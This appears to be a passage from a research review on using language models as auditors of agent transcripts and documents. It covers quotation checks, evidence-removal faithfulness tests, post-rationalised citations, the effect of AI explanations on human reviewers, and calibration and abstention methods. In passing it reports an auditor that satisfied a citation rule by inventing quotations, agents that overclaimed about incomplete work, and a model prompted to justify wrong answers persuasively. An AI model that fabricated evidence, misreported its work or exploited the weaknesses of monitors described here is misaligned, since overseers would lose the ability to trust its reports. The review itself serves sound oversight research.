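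An answer can be wrong even when it is explicitly linked to a quotation. Al Ameen also built a program that derives its answers from quoted passages by fixed rules, so that anyone can rerun the steps. An early version put one firm's staff at 400, quoting a line about salary letters going out to "around 400 of the team". The quotation was real and the program had extracted the number correctly, but the firm employed 450 people and the letters had gone to only some of them.

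### Quotations that cover part of the claim

The medical study found a milder and more common fault. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 models sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and 222 questions that the guidelines answer. The models had to answer each question in two or three sentences and attach a short verbatim quotation to every claim. A program checked the quotations, and another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then judged whether they supported every point of the claim. This judge was given only the question, the claim and the quotations, which may be all a busy doctor would read.

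The table shows seven of the models. Each figure is a share of the claims that model made. The last column comes from a second run, in which the prompt asked for a passage that supports "EVERY point the claim makes" instead of a short passage.

| Model | Claims with a verbatim quotation | Claims fully supported by it | Fully supported, with the stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 88.6% |
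| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 8.3% |

Claude Opus 5 quoted its sources almost perfectly, but the quotations fully supported little more than a third of its claims. Very few quotations were off the subject, and none contradicted the claim. Usually, the quotation lacked a detail that was in the claim. In one answer, Opus advised taking a low dose of aspirin daily from the 12th week of pregnancy to lower the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation recommended the aspirin and gave the dose, but didn't mention the 12th week.

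This seems to be mostly a fault in the model's quoting, not in its knowledge. DeepSeek searched the guideline sections that Opus had read and marked the missing evidence as found for another 316 claims, which would raise the supported share to 85.1%. That figure may be somewhat high, because a program confirmed that the extra passages exist, but only DeepSeek judged whether they fill the gap.

The first prompt also contributed to the problem by asking for short quotations. With the stricter wording, the quotations grew by about a quarter, and the share of quoted claims with full support rose for every model, by 11.3 percentage points on average. GPT-4.1 mini still did worse overall because it attached verbatim quotations to fewer of its claims. Opus's long sentences explain another part of the gap, since they contain more details to support. But even on sentences of fewer than 25 words, Opus's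 quotations fully supported 59% of claims, compared with 81% for GPT-5.4's.

The exact percentages depend on the judge and on chance. Two of the researchers labelled 70 examples by hand and agreed with DeepSeek on about 90% of them. Another model, Grok 4.3, found full support for only 30% of the Opus claims that had a verbatim quotation, compared with DeepSeek's 38%. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the whole test twice, Opus scored about 43% both times. But no plausible correction would close the gap between 98% and 37%.

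Zhang and colleagues wrote questions that the guidelines could answer, and the quotations were usually relevant but incomplete. Many of Al Ameen's questions had no answer in the record, and the quotations were often irrelevant. Verma's legal auditors made a related mistake when they accepted the wrong page of the right case. An auditor will meet all of these situations in practice, and a verbatim check gives the same result in each.

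### Evidence the auditor didn't cite

A citation shows only the evidence the auditor cited. Finding contrary evidence it left out requires reading the rest of the record, and code can do this only when that evidence has a predictable form. For example, a program can check the claim that an agent sent no email by listing every call to the email tool, but it can't list every remark that casts doubt on a diagnosis.

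Xu and colleagues faced this limit when checking their legal answers. String matching could show that a quoted provision was real, but not that the answer covered every relevant provision. They had another language model, GLM-5.2, read the whole statute and score the answers for completeness, among other things. It audited only a sample, and its scores could be wrong.

Long transcripts make omissions more likely. When a transcript is too long for the model to read at once, Scout splits it into segments and audits each separately. In one of Meridian Labs' examples, the final answer is yes if the answer for any segment is yes. Suppose an agent says in one segment that it will delete a customer's files, then changes its mind in the next. An auditor asked whether the agent decided to delete the files could answer yes for the first segment and cite the agent's statement accurately. It would leave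 out the change of mind because it hadn't received the segment containing it.

One partial remedy is to ask for citations on both sides, as the four-label scheme does for conflicting evidence. Code can then check the quotations in the "evidence against" field. But if the field is empty, the reviewer doesn't know whether the record contains no such evidence or the auditor missed it.

Some correct verdicts can't be supported by a quotation. If an agent should have asked for approval and never did, no line of the transcript records the omission, so a rule that discards every verdict without a quotation would discard a correct finding. The studies with quotation rules avoid this problem by limiting where the rules apply. Yang and colleagues require a quotation only for a reported success. Anichkov and colleagues give their match rates only for prohibitions, which makes sense because people often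 breach an obligation by leaving something out. A more useful citation for an omission would identify the part of the record that the auditor searched, so that a reviewer or a program can search it again.

### Does a duty to cite improve the verdicts?

Dubois and colleagues advise auditors to cite the record partly because, in their experience, doing so reduces false reports. A direct test would run the same auditor twice on the same records, once with a citation requirement and once without, and compare recall and false alarm rates between the runs. The studies by Zhang and by Yang address related but different questions.

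Zhang and colleagues compared two prompts that both require quotations. Their comparison shows that a clearer instruction produces better quotations, but not whether the claims became more accurate. Relying on the requirement alone is risky, since one of Yang and colleagues' auditors met it by inventing quotations. A program that checked the quotations removed those false reports.

Requiring a citation could also affect some kinds of fault differently from others. An auditor that must cite a passage may report fewer violations on weak evidence, which would lower the false alarm rate. It may also report fewer omissions, because it has no passage to cite for them, which would lower recall. A test that used only faults with a quotable line would miss this drop in recall.

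Citations save a reviewer time even if they don't make the auditor more accurate, provided the reviewer also reads the messages around the cited one.

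## Right verdicts for wrong reasons

An auditor can reach the right verdict and quote a passage that establishes it, even if it didn't use that passage to reach the verdict. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that has to name the capital of Germany using a set of documents. It answers "Berlin" and cites a document that begins "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The model may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then looked for a document that agreed.

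A citation is *correct* if the document supports the answer. It is *faithful* only if the document also influenced the answer. Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalisation when a model settles on an answer first and finds a source afterwards. A reader can't detect this from the output unless the model cites a document that doesn't support the answer, such as one about Berlin's nightlife that contains the city's name but not the claimed fact.

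### When the record is unusual

Answering from memory does no harm if the question is about Germany's capital, but an audit is supposed to find where a record differs from what people expect. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 loan contracts against the claim that the customer has 14 days to withdraw. The period is 14 days in 950 of them and shorter in the other 50. An auditor that answers "supported" from memory, and cites the withdrawal clause each time, will be right in 95% of cases but miss all 50 contracts with a shorter period.

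Models that grade answers against a supplied reference answer make this kind of mistake when they rely on their own knowledge instead. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers swapped the reference answers for different ones, which the graders often ignored. When the swapped reference matched their own knowledge, the graders were almost as accurate as with the original. They could evidently follow the instructions, but tended not to when the reference contradicted what they knew. *Task Matters* (2025) found the same tendency in GPT-4o. It also warns that stronger models may have the problem too, because GPT-5.2 had the steepest drop in one of its tests of conflict between supplied text and memory.

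Auditors can also make the opposite mistake, as when they trusted an incomplete register over the documents they were given. Shah and colleagues conclude from the published studies that how far a model follows supplied information depends on the task and the form of the information. Anyone running an audit therefore has to test which mistake their own auditor tends to make.

### Removing the evidence and asking again

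The usual test for faithfulness is to delete the cited passage and ask the same question again. If an auditor relied on line 12 of the hotel register to confirm that Mr Novak left on 7 March, deleting that line should change its verdict to "insufficient evidence". In a variant of the test, the date in line 12 is changed to 5 March, and the verdict should become "refuted".

In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *DeFA*, repeated the deletion several times. They gave a model a claim and a numbered list of sentences, and asked for a verdict and the numbers of the sentences it was based on. They then deleted the cited sentences, asked again, and continued this way for four rounds. They used only claims that the full text supports or refutes, so a model that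 relied on the text should end up answering "not enough information".

The table gives results for claims from FEVER, the dataset of claims about Wikipedia articles. Each figure is the share of all claims for which the model gave the original correct verdict.

| Model | Full text | After one deletion | After four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 39% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 20% | 1% |
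| Qwen2.5 32B | 83% | 27% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 47% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, also trained on deleted evidence | 96% | 1% | 0% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that the models rely considerably on their memory. The evidence is strongest for Llama, which still gave its original verdict on about a quarter of the claims after four sets of cited sentences were deleted. It is weak for Gemini, which kept 20% of its verdicts after the first deletion but changed nearly all of those after further deletions. Verdicts based on memory should have survived. Gemini had probably found other sentences that supported the same claims.

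When the record is redundant, a verdict that survives one deletion is poor evidence of post-rationalisation. If line 12 and an invoice both show that Mr Novak left on 7 March, an auditor that bases its verdict on the record will keep that verdict after either one is deleted. Repeating the deletion reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a model can overlook a supporting sentence that remains in the text. Annotators usually mark only enough evidence to settle a claim, so researchers can't be sure that they have deleted all of it.

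The model in the fifth row may have stopped using the label "not enough information" because ordinary fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task, used only claims whose correct label was "supported" or "refuted". This could explain why the row looks like the clearest case of a model that ignores the text. Guessing between two labels would seldom be right 86% of the time, so the model must also have used other information, which could have come from memory, clues in the wording of the claims, or the remaining sentences.

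For the last row, Deng and colleagues trained the model on each claim twice, once with the evidence and once without it, with "not enough information" as the correct answer when the evidence was missing. The training also worked on three other datasets, about science, climate and COVID-19, where the first deletion removed 92% to 96% of the model's accuracy. The training had little effect on accuracy with the full text, except on the climate claims, where the model scored 75%, compared with 84% for the ordinarily fine-tuned version. The figures describe only the models tested, which were all small or inexpensive.

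### What a removal test can establish

Even without redundancy, a removal test can't distinguish a model that ignored a passage from one that already knew the answer and used the passage to confirm it. A person who looks up Germany's capital to make sure would fail the same test, because they would have given the same answer without looking. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) measures influence by withholding one piece of information and sampling four new answers. Under its definition, information that reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway has no influence.

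In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) gave open models an excerpt from an American court decision and asked which of five legal rules the cited precedent stood for. When the researchers replaced the precedent's name with the placeholder "Doe v. Roe", the models changed their choice in at most 21.7% of cases, and at least one model never did. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that this test can't show whether the models ignored the precedent or the rest of the excerpt contained enough to identify the rule.

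A changed verdict isn't conclusive either, because any edit to a prompt can change a close decision. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026) measured this effect in five small models that answer questions about videos and cite regions of the picture. Blacking out the cited regions turned 9.7% of correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 4.5% for regions of the same size at random positions. Nearly half of the changes might therefore have happened whichever regions the researchers covered.

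*ProvenAI* (2026) describes a case where the articles a model cited didn't match the ones that influenced its output. The model cited exactly the two articles that the reference labels identified as evidence. Deleting one of them had little effect, while deleting any one of seven uncited articles changed the answer or the list of citations. Without a comparison like the random regions, it is hard to know how many of those seven mattered because of their content.

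A removal test may still help to decide which answers to check. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer reading-comprehension questions in steps, each with cited passages. A second model estimated how likely each step was to be supported, first with the passages in place and then with their text blanked out. Answers that passed the test were right 81% to 83% of the time, and the others 59% to 62%. But only about a quarter passed, so a reviewer would still have to read most of the answers. The blanking may also have added little. Under the paper's formula, a step that looks unlikely without its passages passes if the second model rates it at least 75% likely with them, and that rating can be made without blanking anything.

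### One citation in seven

Wallat and colleagues took a short phrase from a model's answer, appended it to a document that didn't support the answer, and asked the question again. The original source was still available, so a model that cites where it found the answer should keep the same citation. Command R+, a model built for answering from documents, cited the altered document in up to 57% of cases.

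Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, reproduced the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B. The model received five passages per question and had to end every sentence with one citation. In one case it correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited the article about Ledger. When the researchers added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary instead.

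Khan and Bhuyan added a control that the original test lacked. They measured how often the model cites the altered passage when the passage doesn't contain the planted words, and subtracted that rate. The result depends on where the words go:

- **A retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited.** Taking the words out restores the original prompt exactly, and the model then repeats its original answer, so the control rate is zero.
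- **A passage from an unrelated question.** The model cited such a passage without any planted words in only 0.2% of cases.
- **A passage the model had already cited for another sentence.** The control rate is 100%, because the researchers picked these passages for having a citation. The uncorrected result, that the model cited the altered passage in 79% to 90% of cases, looks alarming but reflects only how they chose the passages.

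The main results come from passages that the model had retrieved but not cited. The table shows how often the citation moved to the altered passage. It also includes three search agents that other researchers trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5 7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
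| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the base model's Wikipedia results as about one unfaithful citation in seven. That is accurate for two of the datasets, but the rate for QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven. The rate on web text is much lower still, so a figure from one collection doesn't describe a model in general.

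Training that rewards correct answers brought no detectable improvement. This makes sense, because the reward depended on the answer, and citing the wrong passage didn't reduce it. R-Search did slightly worse than the base model on all four datasets, though the difference was statistically significant only on web text. The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so it can't rule out a small benefit. The agents also had to work from five supplied passages, although they had been trained to search for their own.

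The gap between 57% and 14% is hard to explain. Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the planted phrase reappeared (63% to 70% of cases), while Khan and Bhuyan counted every answer. If Wallat and colleagues had also counted every answer, their 57% would still have been at least 36%, even if none of the excluded answers had cited the altered document. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the models and the way they cite.

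The test's results also have other possible explanations. Once the researchers have planted the words, the altered passage does contain part of the answer, so a model that cites it may be clumsily following the prompt's instruction to use only the passages. The model may also have taken the answer from the right article and then attached the citation by matching words. In that case, the citation misreports the source, but the answer didn't come from memory. Khan and Bhuyan accept that the model may be following the instruction, and they haven't checked the cases by hand.

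### The experts' reasons and the model's

An auditor can also read the record and reach the right verdict by a different argument from an expert's. Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) examined this in *Beyond Verdicts* with 84 false health claims. Each claim misrepresents a real study that it cites, and expert fact-checkers had already explained the error. Three models read the full study, gave a verdict on the claim and explained their reasoning.

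For each claim that a model correctly judged incorrect, the researchers divided its explanation into reasoning paths. A path consists of one error in the claim's argument, such as generalising too far from limited evidence, and the parts of the study that reveal it. A path matched the experts' if it named the same type of error and three language models judged the wording to mean roughly the same. For paths that didn't match, the researchers checked whether the study supported them and whether they were relevant and sufficient to justify the verdict.

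| Model | Correct verdicts | Reasoning paths | Paths that differed from the experts' | Differing paths judged sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | 158 | 81.0% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.6% | 84 | 88.1% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.4% | 127 | 89.8% | 78% |

GPT-5's reasoning matched the experts' on 32.1% of the 84 claims, Qwen's on 15.5% and Claude's on 8.3%. Given each model's accuracy, GPT-5 reached roughly three-fifths of its correct verdicts through reasoning that differed from the experts', and the other two models reached roughly four-fifths of theirs that way.

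Most of the model's reasoning that differed from the experts' was judged sound, which is plausible because a claim can misrepresent a study in more than one way. In a case about hydroxychloroquine, the experts objected only that the claim generalised too hastily, while the model also objected that the claim left out relevant evidence.

However, the shares of sound paths are probably too high. The three models that wrote the explanations also scored relevance and sufficiency. A researcher who knew which model had produced each path decided whether the study supported it. A second look at the rejected paths raised the share that passed by 5 to 19 percentage points, or more for one model.

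These results complicate scoring an auditor by its stated reason, as Shah and colleagues did with replaced documents. Their rule worked because each fault had only one right reason. If Ghafoor and colleagues had accepted only the experts' reasons, they would have rejected more than 80% of the paths, most of which seem sound.

A sound explanation also doesn't show that the model used the study. When the models judged the claims without the study, all three were right more often (GPT-5 on 84.9% of claims, Qwen on 82.1% and Claude on 76.6%). They may have remembered the claims or the experts' reviews, which are on the public web. The task also changed, from judging whether the study supports the claim to judging whether the claim is true. And since every claim was false, a model that always answered "incorrect" would have scored 100%. Ghafoor and colleagues tested ten recent claims to check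 for memorisation, but accept that ten are too few to be conclusive.

### What explanations do to human reviewers

Organisations often rely on a person to catch an auditor's mistakes, and a fluent explanation can make that person less likely to do so. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, gave 162 people 15 answers each that an AI system had extracted from science news articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had replaced about 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. The participants, in three groups of 54, marked each answer as correct or incorrect with one kind of help:

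- the full article
- the three paragraphs from the article that best matched the answer in a keyword search
- an explanation of the answer by a language model, GPT-OSS 20B

The last two columns of the table follow from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| Help | Time per correct judgement | Accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
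|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| Explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 41% | 2% |

Overall accuracy hardly differed, and the differences weren't statistically significant. But people with an explanation accepted most of the wrong answers, while those with the three paragraphs caught about four in five of them. The explanation group's accuracy stayed high only because most answers were right and the group accepted nearly all of those.

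The participants didn't rate the explanations as more trustworthy than the paragraphs or the article. But they did trust the system that wrote the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the full-article group. Asking reviewers whether they trust an explanation may therefore not reveal how it affects them.

The experiment tested explanations under unfavorable conditions. Irons and colleagues instructed GPT-OSS to justify the answer it was given, but told participants that another AI would check the answer. An auditor asked for a neutral verdict would presumably defend fewer wrong answers. The explanation group couldn't open the article, and the participants were members of the public with little at stake. The researchers suggest that professionals might be harder to persuade, and that explanations that argue both for and against an answer might do less harm.

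Links to the source don't solve the problem if readers don't open them. *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that explanations and links sometimes reduced overreliance on AI in earlier studies, but few people opened the sources.

### Citations attached afterwards

Even if an auditor's explanation doesn't faithfully describe how it reached its verdict, the verdict is justified if a reviewer opens the cited passage and finds that it establishes the claim. Scientists often guess a result before they can prove it, and this doesn't make the proof less valid.

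The experiment by Irons and colleagues supports this reply. They found their three paragraphs by searching after the answer was given, and Wallat and colleagues classify citations found this way as unfaithful by design. The paragraphs had no influence on the answers, yet the people who read them caught more wrong answers than anyone else. For a reviewer who checks every verdict, a citation's correctness matters much more than its faithfulness.

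But those paragraphs came from a keyword search, which could return text that contradicted the answer. An auditor that reaches a verdict first and then looks for a supporting passage may leave out the line that corrects Mr Novak's departure date. Searching the record separately for each claim, and showing the reviewer the results next to the auditor's citation, would reduce this risk.

The reply also covers only the verdicts that someone checks. If a person reads 50 of the 1,000 loan contracts and accepts the auditor's verdicts on the rest, the 50 will mostly be ordinary contracts, where the record matches the auditor's memory. Correct citations on ordinary contracts don't show what the auditor does with an unusual one. A direct test would be to change the withdrawal period in a few dozen contracts and count how often the verdict changes with it.

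## Confidence and the option to abstain

A person who has time to read only 50 verdicts out of 1,000 should read the ones most likely to be wrong. To help find them, an auditor can attach a confidence figure to each verdict, as CAISI's reviewers do with their scores from 1 to 10. A program can also use the figure to withhold doubtful verdicts, which is called *abstaining*, and send those cases to a person. An abstention indicates doubt about the auditor's reading of the record, while an "insufficient evidence" verdict means the record itself has a gap.

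### Calibration and ranking

An auditor is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. If fewer are correct, it is *overconfident*. An auditor can rank its verdicts well, giving right ones higher confidence than wrong ones, and still be badly calibrated. The table shows ten hypothetical verdicts from such an auditor.

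| Verdict | Stated confidence | Outcome | Rescaled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | Right | 95% |
| B | 98% | Right | 90% |
| C | 97% | Right | 85% |
| D | 96% | Right | 75% |
| E | 95% | Wrong | 65% |
| F | 94% | Right | 60% |
| G | 93% | Right | 50% |
| H | 92% | Wrong | 35% |
| I | 91% | Wrong | 25% |
| J | 90% | Wrong | 20% |

The stated confidence averages 94.5%, but only six of the ten verdicts are right. A program that accepted every verdict with a confidence of 90% or above would accept all four errors. But a reviewer who checked only the three verdicts with the lowest confidence would find three of those errors.

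The usual measure of ranking is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Six right and four wrong verdicts make 24 pairs, and the right verdict has higher confidence in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 0.92. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong verdicts tend to get higher confidence than right ones. To measure calibration, researchers often group verdicts by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of verdicts that are right, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of verdicts in its group. All ten verdicts here fall in the group from 90% to 100%, so the *calibration error* is the gap between their average confidence of 94.5% and the 60% that are right, which is 0.345.

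The confidences in the last column have been rescaled to fix the calibration. They now average 82% for the top five verdicts, of which four are right, and 38% for the bottom five, of which two are right. The order hasn't changed, so the AUROC is still 0.92. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that any rescaling that keeps the order leaves the AUROC unchanged, so such rescaling can't help an auditor that ranks badly. For example, an auditor that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which verdicts to read.

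*CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a real case close to this extreme. The researchers rescaled a judge model's probabilities by dividing the log-odds by a single number, called the temperature. A temperature of 3, for example, turns 95% into 73%. Rescaling cut the calibration error from 0.235–0.402 to 0.032–0.062. On HaluEval, where the judge compares answers with supplied evidence, the AUROC for detecting the judge's errors was still only 0.495.

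### Where the figure comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the auditor for one. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that models mostly gave multiples of five between 80% and 100%, perhaps because they imitate how people write. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, still state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

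Another source of confidence scores is the probability the model assigns to the word "yes" or "no" as it writes the verdict. Language models write one token at a time and compute a probability for every possible next token. Many companies keep these probabilities private. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) notes that Anthropic doesn't provide them for Claude, and OpenAI doesn't for its reasoning models while reasoning is switched on.

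Running the auditor several times and counting how often it gives the same verdict works with any model, but it takes more compute and measures consistency rather than accuracy. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged how honestly agents had reported work they left incomplete. It gave the same verdict in all eight runs on 705 of 774 transcripts. Those verdicts could still be wrong, because an auditor can misread a transcript the same way every time. Disagreement between different models can also be a warning sign.

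A *probe* is a simple formula that estimates whether a verdict is right from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing its output. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that activations contain well-calibrated information about accuracy, but that the confidence a model states is almost unrelated to that information.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compared these sources on judges that choose the better of two answers. The table shows results for two of the judges on JudgeBench, a hard set of questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

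| Source of confidence | Llama 70B: calibration error | Llama 70B: AUROC | Qwen 32B: calibration error | Qwen 32B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.145 | 0.58 | 0.107 | 0.69 |
| Token probability | not reported | 0.51 | not reported | 0.51 |
| Majority of ten runs | 0.224 | not reported | 0.198 | not reported |
| Probe | 0.077 | 0.58 | 0.059 | 0.71 |

Compared with the judges' stated confidence, the probe nearly halved the calibration error but hardly improved the ranking. On RewardBench, an easier benchmark, its confidence was too low, and stated confidence was better calibrated for all six of the main judges. High confidence does little harm when nearly every verdict is right. Training a probe requires labelled verdicts and access to the model's activations, so customers of a closed model cannot use one.

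### How overconfident current models are

Overconfidence is common but not universal. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been present. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on every type of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model released at about the same time, was so overconfident that it scored worse than guessing every answer and stating 25% confidence each time. Four other models scored below that baseline. These were general questions, so the models' ranking may not carry over to audits.

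*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that is closer to an audit and includes GPT-6 Astra. Models chose the better of two answers and gave a probability for the choice. GPT-6 Astra, at low reasoning effort, reported at least 90% confidence in 25% to 41% of its wrong choices. The figure for JEV, a commercial model that returns only a label and probabilities, was 12% to 21%.

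*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents that answer questions from evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence between 90 and 100 for almost every answer, while Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale. When the researchers buried the evidence, the agents still gave many wrong answers with high confidence, though the share depended on how the researchers scored the answers. These results are a reason not to read "95% confident" as a 5% chance of error before comparing that auditor's stated confidence with labelled verdicts.

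### VERDI: confidence from the written analysis

Qi and colleagues, who work at the job-search company Indeed, estimate confidence from the analysis an auditor writes before its verdict. VERDI needs no extra calls to the model. It works in three steps:

1. The prompt tells the auditor to list the separate claims, check each against the source, and combine the results into a verdict.
2. A program calculates three signals from the written analysis. *Step-verdict alignment* is the share of the auditor's intermediate conclusions that point the same way as the verdict. *Claim-level margin* is the share of claims on the majority side, so it is 1 if every claim gets the same result. *Evidence grounding* is the share of quoted text that approximately matches the source. The program also counts the words, hedges such as "partially", negatives such as "not", and quotations.
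3. A logistic regression, a formula that turns weighted inputs into a probability, combines these seven figures. Qi and colleagues fit the weights to labelled verdicts.

In the paper's example, a text claims that a job applicant has five years of Python experience, holds a cloud computing certificate and led a team of 12. The résumé confirms the first two claims but doesn't mention the team, so the auditor answers "no". The paper scores all three signals at two-thirds, but by its own definition the alignment should be one-third, because only the finding about the team supports "no".

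The example also shows that the signal can make a correct verdict look doubtful when a claim has several parts. "No" is the right answer because one part is unsupported, but the two confirmed parts lower the alignment.

The table shows AUROC on public datasets. The two GPT models judged news summaries, FEVER claims and scientific claims. The Qwen models judged only the news summaries and FEVER claims.

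| Model | Token probabilities | VERDI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.37–0.52 | 0.72–0.91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | unavailable | 0.66–0.80 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.37–0.49 | 0.68–0.70 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.32–0.48 | 0.56–0.64 |

Token probabilities were almost useless with GPT-4.1-mini because at least 99.4% of them were above 0.999. The auditor had to answer in JSON and wrote its analysis before its verdict, which probably left little doubt about the verdict's wording. On the three Qwen models, wrong verdicts tended to have higher token probabilities than right ones, so a reviewer who used them to choose what to read would have done worse than by picking at random.

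VERDI clearly beats token probabilities, but the evidence for why it works is weaker. Qi and colleagues argue that when an auditor makes a mistake, its reasoning often contradicts its conclusion. Yet in their comparison of inputs, simple word and quotation counts did better than the three signals on three of four datasets. On FEVER, the number of negatives alone reached 0.718, against 0.737 for the full formula. The margins of error are wide, and the largest Qwen model's result on FEVER, 0.56 plus or minus 0.19, could be chance.

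Even so, VERDI could save reviewers a lot of work. In one of Indeed's own tests, GPT-5.4-mini checked details such as dates and quantities and was right 83.7% of the time. VERDI flagged 22.9% of the model's verdicts, which included 87.7% of all its errors. Results would probably be somewhat worse on new data, because the researchers used the threshold that worked best on this data. VERDI also misses errors when the analysis is consistent but mistaken. On FEVER, 59% of wrong verdicts had an alignment of at least 0.8.

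### Reusing a correction on another task

VERDI's formula and every method of rescaling have to be fitted to labelled verdicts, and a correction fitted to one dataset often fails on others. VERDI's formula, fitted to Indeed's data, had an AUROC of only 0.52 on news summaries.

Afrin and Shihab tested how well rescaling fitted in one field works in another, across 1,176 such transfers. Thirteen judges stated the probability that an answer was right, in eight fields including arithmetic, code and summarisation. For each pair of fields, the researchers fitted the rescaling to 24 labelled answers in one field and tested it on 24 answers in the other. They measured the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a judge that always states 50% scores 0.25.

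The table covers eight small open models on the main 448 transfers. The models' average score before any correction was 0.414, so they would have done better by stating 50% every time.

| Correction | Labelled answers used to fit it | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 24 from another field | −0.05 | 34% |
| Temperature | 24 from another field | −0.15 | 13% |
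| Temperature | All seven other fields | −0.16 | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 from the new field | −0.17 | 9% |

Platt scaling stretches or shrinks the log-odds, as temperature scaling does, but it also shifts them up or down. When fitted on only 24 answers, it can mostly reflect how often the judge was right in the old field. In a fifth of the fits, it gave every answer about the same probability, almost regardless of the one the judge had stated.

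Stronger judges already had better probabilities, so a correction fitted in another field could do more harm. For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted in another field made 55% of transfers worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with a score of 0.232 and also got worse on average. When the researchers instead fitted Platt scaling to 16 answers from the new field, Claude's score improved by about 0.05 and no transfer got worse. The Claude results cover only one model and 24 test answers per transfer, which is very few.

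Comparing the judge's accuracy in the two fields doesn't reliably show whether a correction will carry over. The correlation between the accuracy gap and the effect of Platt scaling was 0.25, and only 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Both correlations could be due to chance. Two types of loan contract are more alike than arithmetic and summarisation, so an auditor's correction may carry over better between them. But labelling 16 cases takes little time and is safer than assuming that the correction will carry over.

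### Abstaining with a limit on errors

An auditor can abstain without any statistics if "uncertain" is one of its allowed answers. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested a fact-checker that answered "uncertain" on 6 of 95 claims and was right on 87 of the other 89. This is a good result, but with only 89 answers the true error rate could be as high as about 7%, and the method does not guarantee that the rate stays below a chosen limit.

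Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, describe a method that does set a limit. In its basic form, it works like this:

1. People label a sample of cases, and the auditor gives a verdict and a confidence figure for each.
2. A program tries a confidence threshold, ignores the verdicts below it, and counts the errors among the rest.
3. From that count, it calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. The bound allows for luck and will be too low for at most 5% of samples.
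4. It keeps the threshold that lets through the most verdicts while the bound stays within the limit. On new cases, the auditor abstains whenever its confidence is below that threshold.

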